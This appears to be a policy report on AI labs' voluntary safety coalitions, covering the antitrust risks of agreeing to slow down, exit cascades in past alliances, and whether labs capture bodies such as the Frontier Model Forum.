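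These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest explains 44 percent of it on average. Gan also chose the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how valuable the prize would have to be to explain that speed, but it cannot prove that labs race for the prize. It also assumes that labs ignore earnings from customers along the way when making decisions, and that all labs are equal, so it leaves out the laggard that gains least from restraint.

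The result about pledges has a narrow basis. Each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can punish another for cheating. In the repeated game, labs keep promises only because they fear a later response. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed as they go. According to Gan's summary of their work, a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, though firms that can hide their capabilities find it harder to hold back together.

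Labs that could monitor each other closely might therefore keep a pledge that fails in Gan's model, but they would have little time to respond to cheating. At full speed, the labs in the model take about 15 months to get halfway to the most advanced AI and only about three more to get the rest of the way. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months, during which an auditor on a quarterly schedule would visit about once.

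## Exit, rival pacts and the loss of a sponsor

A lab that no longer wants to keep a joint promise can leave the coalition instead of cheating. Leaving is more honest but can do more damage, because every other member sees it at once and has to decide whether to stay.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). One of his first examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept serving its customers badly although lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about reliable transport, and who would have complained the loudest, had moved to the roads. The railway's managers could bear the lost income because the state covered it.

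A coalition that asks too little of its members can lose its most demanding ones. GLS Bank, a small German ethical lender, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2023 because other members kept financing fossil fuels. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it doubted that the partnership changed how companies behaved. After each departure, the remaining members were on average more comfortable with low standards.

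Hirschman thought that complaints work best when members can leave but are slow to do so. Leaders can ignore members who can't leave, and members who can leave too easily don't bother to complain. He also noticed that leaving an organization doesn't always free a member from its effects. A family that moves its child from a bad state school to a private one still lives among people whom the state school educated. Similarly, a lab that quits a safety coalition is still exposed to accidents at the labs it left, which gives it some reason to stay and argue.

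A made-up example shows how one large departure can start others. Suppose membership is worth one point to each firm for every percent of the market that the members cover, because the public puts more trust in a broader coalition. Each firm also bears its own cost of belonging:

| Firm | Share of the market | Cost of belonging |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 75 |
| B | 20% | 70 |
| C | 15% | 55 |
| D | 10% | 45 |
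| E | 10% | 30 |
| F | 5% | 20 |

With all six firms inside, membership is worth 100 points to each, and everyone stays. If A leaves, membership is worth 60 points, so B leaves too. The value then falls to 40, so C leaves, followed in turn by D, E and F. If any firm other than A leaves first, the value never falls below 80 and nobody follows.

This gives A an unwritten veto. The coalition would collapse if A left, so the other five would rather drop a rule than lose A. Their fear that A will leave is only partly justified, because A gains 25 points from membership and would be foolish to leave over a rule that causes it a 10-point loss.

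Real members don't publish such numbers, and some have reasons to stay that are unrelated to the size of the group. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, no other country followed.

### The banks that left one after another

The finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions financed by their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors. By 2024 the alliance had about 140 members, including the six largest American banks.

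Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America left before the end of the year. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase followed in the first week of January. Canada's six biggest banks left later that month, and several large Japanese banks left in March.

The remaining members then tried to make membership easier by voting in April 2025 to drop the requirement that targets fit a limit of 1.5 degrees of warming. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. At the end of August the alliance suspended its work and asked its members whether it should stop having members and become a source of guidance. On 3 October it announced that they had agreed, and it closed immediately, with more than a hundred banks still members.

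The order of events resembles the example. Barclays said it left because most global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. But the same pressure could have reached each bank separately, since the Canadian, Japanese and British banks also do much business in the United States. A bank would probably rather cite other banks' departures than admit that it feared American politicians. Both explanations are probably partly true.

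The six American banks stayed in the alliance for two years after 19 state attorneys general demanded documents about it from them in October 2022, so legal risk alone does not explain when they left. Trump's election made membership much riskier politically, and no court ever had to decide whether the alliance was lawful.

Membership may also have mattered little to the banks. "Business as Usual" (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut credit to the sectors they had promised to clean up any more than banks without them. If membership barely changed a bank's lending, its main benefit was reputation, which even moderate political pressure could outweigh.

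### The advertisers who closed their own alliance

The World Federation of Advertisers created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in June 2019, three months after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. The alliance had more than a hundred members, including advertisers, agencies and platforms. They wrote common definitions of harmful content, so that a company could tell any platform what kinds of content its ads should not appear beside. The alliance had two full-time staff.

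On 10 July 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the alliance of organising boycotts. On 6 August the social network X sued the federation and four member companies (Unilever, Mars, CVS Health and Ørsted), alleging that they had agreed to withhold advertising after Elon Musk bought the network in 2022. Two days later the federation told its members that it was closing the alliance. It denied breaking the law and said the accusations had drained its limited resources.

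The sponsor closed this body within two days of the lawsuit, not after a chain of departures, so legal cost is a much better explanation here than it is for the banks. Many members could easily have paid for a long defence, but X named the small central office as its first defendant, and the members had little reason to volunteer for the fight. Coalitions are usually slow to act because their centre is weak, and that weakness also made this one easy to destroy with a lawsuit.

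In both cases political opponents broke up a coalition without winning in court. But both cases are on record because the coalitions collapsed, and others have survived similar attacks. Climate Action 100+, an investors' group, lost State Street and JPMorgan's asset-management arm in February 2024 and kept operating.

### Whether AI labs may agree to slow down

AI labs face the same legal danger. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, an approach called the rule of reason, but they automatically condemn a bare agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output. People who win a private antitrust suit collect three times their losses.

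On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. He asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals have certain safety discussions. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs claim that the heads of the other three companies confirmed an agreement on the day of the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

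The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they object to competitors deciding privately how to handle the danger, but not to the companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Precedent gives them some support. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and left that judgement to Congress.

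The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that an agreement existed. An executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised to train models more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to a July 2026 statement, which appears to be "Pacing the Frontier". That statement is weak evidence of an agreement because its signatories asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally does not apply to joint requests to government.

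The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers who say they were denied a better chatbot could face the same objection.

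Three kinds of cooperation carry quite different legal risks:

- Labs share safety findings when they tell each other about a weakness, an attack or an incident. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice stated that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats, so this is the safest kind, provided the labs don't also discuss prices or product plans.
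- Labs set standards when they agree on tests or safeguards that any model should meet. Courts usually judge this under the rule of reason.
- Labs agree on pace when they decide together how fast to train models or when to release them. A court could see this as rivals limiting output.

The American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp makes the case for standards in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2026). He points out that some 600 private standard-setting organisations operate in the United States and that courts have tolerated them for a century. He relies mainly on *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators. The court upheld a private foundation's construction requirements because they were reasonable, manufacturers could know them in advance, and states could use them in their own rules. He also thinks that members of a standard-setting organisation may legally agree not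 to use or release a product that its process has identified as unsafe. But he doubts that courts would accept a bare agreement to restrain innovation, because competitors would choose the pace that earned them the most.

A 1969 case against American car makers supports his suspicion. The Justice Department accused the companies of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay equipment that would have reduced the fumes. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Their programme had a public purpose and respectable members, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was speeding up the work or holding it back.

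Standards can be abused too. Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel electrical conduit got the National Fire Protection Association to reject a plastic rival. According to the Supreme Court's ruling in that case, *Allied Tube* (1988), the steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. They were able to buy the result because the association's individual members had votes.

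Agreements on standards are also harder to separate from agreements on pace in practice than in law. If labs agree to release no model until it passes a common test for dangerous abilities, they have set a standard, but a difficult test delays all of them. That rule is much easier to defend legally than a promise to wait six months, because a lab that solves the safety problem early can release its model early. Agreements on pace therefore carry the most legal risk, although Gan's racing model suggests they would reduce the danger most. Sharing findings is easiest to defend but does little to slow a race.

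### What officials and lawyers have said

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to Amodei's request by saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because together these could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion, and also quotes similar criticism from Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian lab Cohere.

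Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big labs want a barrier against competitors. By 7 October, the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributed the charge to the administration. Koenig also reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. If that is right, Ferguson's suspicion looks more reasonable. He may still be wrong about the motive, since a company that sincerely feared a race would ask for the same thing.

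The labs disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied to Amodei that the work could begin without one, according to Fortune, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Most competition officials think such talks are lawful anyway. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption. A lawyer at V&E also thinks the debate has understated how much the labs are allowed to do together (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

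Mondaq lists several ways to clarify the legal position. The Justice Department could publish new guidance, as it was reportedly considering, or issue a business-review letter telling a company whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The FTC can give advisory opinions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also lets joint research partners limit their liability to ordinary rather than triple damages if they notify the government first. Congress later extended this protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

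None of these would stop a private lawsuit, because agencies can promise only that they themselves won't sue. Mondaq warns that determined private plaintiffs may still sue over legitimate safety measures. Only Congress can grant a real exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies at one stage of the 2026 negotiations over the annual defence bill.

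The subscribers' suit was still at an early stage in November, and the class was only a proposed one. SpaceXAI had tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company's part. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to slow down. But the suit already gives each lab a reason to limit its dealings with the others, and the advertisers' alliance closed at an even earlier stage of its own case.

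### Four pacts with different members

Overlapping pacts can also fragment the industry even if no member leaves. The latest pact is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026. The heads of government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that appears in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

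The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results in one public collection. Developers promised to let qualified outside experts evaluate their models and to have a way of shutting them down. Governments said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. The declaration is not binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

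The table compares the companies behind the Paris call with those in three other arrangements. The names for the White House Accord come from NDTV Profit's report of the signing in September 2026.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | SAFA plan | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
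| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four pacts, and ten of the fifteen companies belong to just one. SpaceXAI has joined neither the Forum nor the Paris call, although its owner publicly backed Amodei's proposal. No Chinese developer has joined any of the four, so companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would not be covered even if every signatory kept its word.

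A company's absence from a pact is poor evidence of its intentions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google did not sign in Paris. But Google takes part in the other three, so it can hardly object to cooperation in general. It may have disliked a particular clause, or preferred not to sign what its own government had not signed. The call also remains open to new signatories. Amazon and Microsoft may have stayed out of the Accord because nobody invited them. To show that a company refused, an outsider would need to see the invitation it received and its answer.

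Attendance is also weak evidence of endorsement. ABC Color reports that the American treasury secretary and representatives of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were at the Paris meeting, but none of those countries is on the Canadian list. Global News counts Japan among the first endorsers, so the list of governments was not quite settled in the first days.

It is harder to say whether overlapping pacts do any harm. A company can join the easiest one and advertise its membership, and outsiders may not know the difference. Something similar happened in American forestry, where the industry's trade association launched its own certification programme soon after environmental groups helped to found the Forest Stewardship Council. But "Comparing Forest Certification Schemes" (Christine Overdevest, 2010) found that the industry programme gradually tightened its rules because environmental groups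 kept publicly comparing it with the Council's stricter one. Having several pacts also gives some protection, since a lawsuit that destroys one need not destroy the rest.

Whether AI follows this pattern will depend on whether anyone can make such comparisons. A critic can compare two forest standards line by line because both are long documents, but in November 2026 SAFA was still only a plan and the Paris call was mostly a promise to write a framework later. The same few safety teams would have to supply staff, data and reports to every organization their company has joined.

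### When the sponsor changes its mind

Governments can also sponsor coalitions, and an election can change what a government wants from one. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, though it had no power to stop a release.

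President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of this work on his first day in office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was to keep its voluntary agreements with developers and continue testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against what he considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. That September it published a critical evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

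The American institute also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were nine countries and the European Union. They tested models together to find out why institutes in different countries got different results. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name refers to a method, measurement, instead of a goal, safety, which suits a government that wants to measure AI systems without appearing to restrict them.

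The United States may have got this change by using its position as the largest member. Without it, the network would have lost its best access to the companies that build the leading models, so the other members had good reason to accept a name that kept it in. If so, the United States had the same kind of veto as firm A in the made-up example, but there is no public evidence that it threatened to leave. Britain had its own reasons to accept the change, having renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one.

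Calling any of this capture by industry would require evidence that the labs asked for it, and their known wishes suggest the opposite. In October 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies and organisations urged Congress to give the American institute a permanent legal basis. "Capture by a government" is not quite right either, because the institute was never supposed to restrain the government that ran it. The Commerce Department created the institute and was entitled to change its work.

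CAISI and the renamed network both adapted, and the work that survived was the technical testing that a new administration could support. CAISI went on testing models. Governments still found the network useful almost a year after the change, since the Paris call relies on it for its common framework, according to ABC Color. But CAISI must now also promote American technology and oppose foreign rules, which gives it a reason to judge American models gently and Chinese ones harshly. To find out whether it does, an outsider would have to give both sets of models the same tests and compare the results with CAISI's.

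## Capture, and how it would be shown for the labs' own bodies

Scholars first studied capture in government agencies, which had legal powers and an official duty to the public. An industry that captured such an agency gained control of something it did not own. The labs founded the Frontier Model Forum, pay for it and sit on its board, so it is less clear what capturing it would mean or how an outsider could show it.

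### From ageing agencies to a standard of proof

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that American regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. A public outcry leads to the commission's creation, often after years of political struggle. In its youth the commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces companies with better lawyers. The public then loses interest while the companies keep attending every hearing, and the commission settles into managing the industry with the industry's consent. In old age it protects the established firms. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the regulated firms are eventually the only ones still following the commission's work.

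Some agencies never age in this way, and others are friendly to business from the start. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler tried to explain the friendly ones by treating regulation as something an industry gets from politicians in exchange for votes and money. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each consumer a few cents, so only the firms fight over it. Often they want the government to keep competitors out. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the 1930s tended to set tighter weight limits for trucks where trucks threatened the railways more, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks.

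Stigler's theory that industries get the regulation they want is too broad. In 1978 Congress opened American air travel to competition although most of the large airlines had opposed it. Stigler also inferred control mainly from who gained, but a rule can help an industry and the public at once.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore demanded more evidence in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection of studies that they edited. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture has to establish three things:

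- what the public interest was, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry acted to bring this about, and did enough to plausibly have caused it.

They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the industry has damaged a regulation that is still worth having. Carpenter added the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms weaken rules, whereas Stigler was interested in rules that keep out competitors. A safety standard that lobbying has weakened may therefore be a case of capture and still be worth keeping.

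The second and third conditions are easiest to check when an agency publishes its drafts. In a 2006 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared draft federal rules with the public comments on them and the final versions, and found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses had asked for. Outsiders could study a coalition of labs the same way if it published its drafts and its members' comments.

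### Influence through admiration and acquaintance

James Kwak, a law professor, wrote a chapter of the same book about what he called cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's views without any bribe or threat. In his account, regulators may adopt the views of people they identify with, people they consider cleverer or more successful than themselves, or people they know socially and would rather not disappoint. He thought these pressures matter most when a question is technical and the evidence does not settle it. His main example was the supervision of American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

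Cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with a bank may simply have found its arguments convincing. A study could test for it by showing officials the same argument, attributed at random to a famous lab or a little-known university. If officials found the argument more persuasive under the lab's name, the lab's status would be part of the reason they agreed.

Kwak's idea also covers cases that don't meet the requirement that the industry must have acted. A lab that invites officials to its dinners and hires their colleagues has done something to win them over. Officials may be just as lenient toward a lab that has done nothing of the kind, because they admire its engineers. On the definition used here, only the first lab could have captured them, but the second case still needs a remedy, such as recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds.

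### Studies of influence in AI

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for these kinds of influence in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewers showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

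Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the influence of industry money and computing power on academics in 10, and the status of technical experts and executives in 7. One interviewee said that opponents of regulation present the people who build AI as the only ones who understand it, and dismiss outside experts as "old". No interviewee suggested that officials identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance.

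Most interviewees worried about corrosive capture, in which rules are weak or absent. Only three discussed the use of rules to keep out competitors. One of those three thought the labs had no such aim because they had not yet sold their products successfully, a reason that no longer holds. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it has while the debate is still going on.

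In the interviews, an expert at a technical research organisation called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. A forum of labs can produce such a consensus without lobbying anyone.

The study records what informed people believed, which is weaker evidence than documents showing what companies did. The sample was not random and came partly through the researchers' contacts. By design, the study excluded influence that benefits the public, so it cannot show how much of the industry's influence is harmful.

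Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched for them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles.

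The labels depended heavily on judgement. Before the discussion, the two people had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those researchers had shared but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, which is right, because a news report that a company lobbied does not show that it succeeded. They nonetheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their study gives a useful list of things to look for, but it does not show how far capture has gone.

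Their list includes standard-setting in consortia, in which companies develop and dictate practices without involving the other people affected. This describes an opportunity for capture. They also cite a case that comes closer to the full standard of proof. Critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft, say that each version was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. If so, the weakening is visible in the drafts, but the critics still have to show that the companies caused it.

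### Whether an industry can capture its own creation

One view is that founders cannot capture a body that was always theirs. If six labs set up a forum and it does what they want, people who call this capture may only be disappointed that the forum was not a regulator.

But the labs' bodies promise safety to the public, and officials and customers may rely on that promise. Founders can betray such a promise, as the Rockefeller plan for Colorado miners showed. If a body has favoured its founders from the start, there is no better period to compare its conduct with, so it has to be judged against its stated purpose. Meeting Carpenter and Moss's second condition then means showing a gap between what the body promised and what it does.

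Even a wide gap does not prove capture. A body may lack its own staff, its own money or the right to publish without permission simply because nobody arranged for them. Such a body has failed to become independent, and the remedy for that is different from the remedy for capture. New money might help a neglected body, but not one whose founders veto every strong proposal.

Suppose two forums publish the same sentence: "Developers should consider testing models for dangerous abilities before release." In the first forum, the staff had written that developers must test and must delay any model that fails. Two companies objected, one threatened to leave, and the staff replaced "must" with "should consider". In the second, the staff also wanted a strict rule, but they found that none of the available tests reliably predicted real harm. They wrote the weaker sentence to avoid giving a poor test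 false authority.

The public gets equally little from both forums, but only the first meets the conditions for capture, and even there the definition used here requires a pattern rather than a single episode. An outsider could not distinguish the forums by their published standards alone and would also need the drafts, the members' objections and the staff's reasons.

The forums' later conduct would also help tell them apart. When a reliable test appears, the second forum should tighten its standard, while the first will probably find another reason to wait. Even if the second forum's staff are sincerely uncertain, its members may have caused the weak standard by refusing to let anyone study which tests work. Tobacco companies did something similar when they paid for research that prolonged doubt about whether smoking causes cancer.

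### The argument from money and votes

Critics who say that the labs have captured their own safety bodies usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The labs pay for these bodies.
2. The labs govern them.
3. What the bodies produce favours the labs.
4. The labs' money and votes explain why it does.

The first premise is true of the Frontier Model Forum, which is funded by its members' fees, according to its *Our mission*. It would also be largely true of SAFA, the planned standards authority. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal inspired SAFA, wrote in July 2026 that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He argued that testing the most powerful models requires world-class staff and a lot of computing power.

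Industry funding does not always give companies control. Companies' fees supply nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, but the law sets them, so a drug company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision. A lab that can resign from a forum and stop paying its fee has much more power over it. Critics of the labs also have funders, and MacArthur and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative are among those supporting the laboratory behind *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. That money is less worrying because it does not come from the companies being criticized, but anyone who treats funding alone as proof of capture would also have to dismiss a lot of critical research.

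Supporters of the labs can accept and defend the second premise, because the labs have knowledge that nobody else has. A policy brief from Mila, the Quebec research institute, concedes that overseers may need the ability to anticipate new risks, which only people close to frontier development have, but adds that letting private companies become the only judges of such knowledge invites "informational capture". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise warns that policymakers who know they are ignorant turn for help to dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Fast change and the concentration of resources in a few firms make the problem worse.

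The need for the labs' knowledge justifies consulting them, inspecting them and hiring their former staff, but not giving them every vote. Drug companies know their products better than anyone, yet they hand over their trial data and the government decides whether to approve them. A lab body could likewise staff its technical committees with lab employees and give most of its board seats to people from outside the labs.

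The third premise is only partly true. Some of the research the labs have paid for is uncomfortable for them. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The 2025 paper on the test reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. The labs also want different things. For example, a rule against publishing model weights would suit a company that sells access to its models and hurt one that gives them away.

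A result that suits the labs may also suit the public. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal sellers of alcohol and the churchgoers who both supported bans on its legal sale. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes in its summary of his idea that such alliances need not be cynical. Safety campaigners and a large lab could sincerely support the same test, even if it burdened the lab's smaller rivals.

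The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Lobbying could produce weak standards, but so could scientific uncertainty, a small staff, decisions by consensus or fear of an antitrust suit. If the members' interests are the cause, the body's output should change when those interests change. Meta, which was giving away its model weights, joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. An outsider could check whether the Forum became more lenient about open models afterwards, although it had published little by then. Without such evidence, the argument shows only that the labs have the means and a motive to steer these bodies.

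### The Partnership on AI's mixed board

The Partnership on AI is a useful comparison because companies founded it but do not hold all the board seats. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016 to develop good practice in AI and public understanding of it. It opened membership to universities, charities and news organisations, and gave companies half the seats on its first full board.

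The equal division was less clear than it looked, because one of the seats outside the founding companies went to Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. The choice was reasonable in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit. A few years later, both OpenAI and Amodei's own company, Anthropic, were among the largest commercial developers. A board's balance can therefore shift after its members join, as they and their organizations change.

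When Access Now resigned in October 2020, it wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role there was shrinking. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and the Partnership had not endorsed one. The letter is good evidence that a demanding member had found the Partnership ineffective. It does not establish capture, because Access Now did not show that companies had blocked a ban the Partnership would otherwise have supported. Companies have no need to capture a body that has no power over them, because they can ignore it.

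The Partnership's work since then is mixed. In 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, and asked the organisations that adopted it to publish accounts of how they applied it. Outsiders can check these accounts, though the organisations are reporting on themselves. In the same year it issued guidance on releasing large models, which recommended caution about making the most advanced ones openly available. This was less convenient for Meta, then a member, than for labs that kept their models closed. Critics could fairly say that the advice suited some large companies, but it is hard to argue that it suited the labs as a group.

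A mixed board therefore did not give the Partnership influence over its corporate members. But it let Access Now observe the Partnership from inside, and when Access Now resigned, it told the public what it had seen. A board of company representatives would have been unlikely to do that.

### The Frontier Model Forum's record

The Frontier Model Forum has less distance from its members in almost every formal respect:

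| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2016 | 2023 |
| American tax status | Charity | Business league |
| Members | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Six companies |
| Board | Companies and others | One representative of each company |
| Income | Companies and foundations | Members' fees |

The Frontier Model Forum is a business league, or 501(c)(6) organisation in American tax law, which exists to promote the common interests of a line of business. Business leagues may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. Its founders chose a structure made for serving members, though its declared mission is the safety and security of frontier AI.

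To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have "a proven commitment to AI safety" (*Membership*), and intend to contribute. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. These criteria exclude evaluators, universities and campaigners, as well as companies whose best model is more than a year behind. The safety criterion is meaningful only if the Forum has refused a company because of it, or would expel one.

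The founders of the Frontier Model Forum originally planned for some outside influence. Its launch announcement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and perspectives to guide the Forum's priorities. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only an executive director and the operating board of company representatives. The missing advisory board is the most promising lead for anyone who suspects capture, but it would count as capture only if the board lapsed because the founders opposed it. They may instead not have got round to it, or may have found other ways of consulting outsiders.

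The Forum's budget is small. Its revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025. It spent 55 percent of its money on programmes in one of those years and 61 percent in the other, and most of the rest on administration. An organisation of this size can write reports and arrange meetings, but it could hardly test the members' models itself.

The AI Safety Fund has a separate budget. Its first round, run by the Meridian Institute, gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The Forum ran the second round itself and gave more than $5.2 million to 11. A body that the labs control therefore now chooses which researchers get money to study the dangers of the labs' products. This makes the fund less independent, but it happened because Meridian closed, and nothing suggests that the labs caused the closure.

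The subjects of the grants also changed a little. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI among the aims of the first round. The list for the second round has biological and cyber risks, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Two short lists are too little evidence to show a shift from faults in the labs' models towards misuse by outsiders, since a study of agents may well cover deception. A researcher with the applications and the reasons for each decision could test for one properly.

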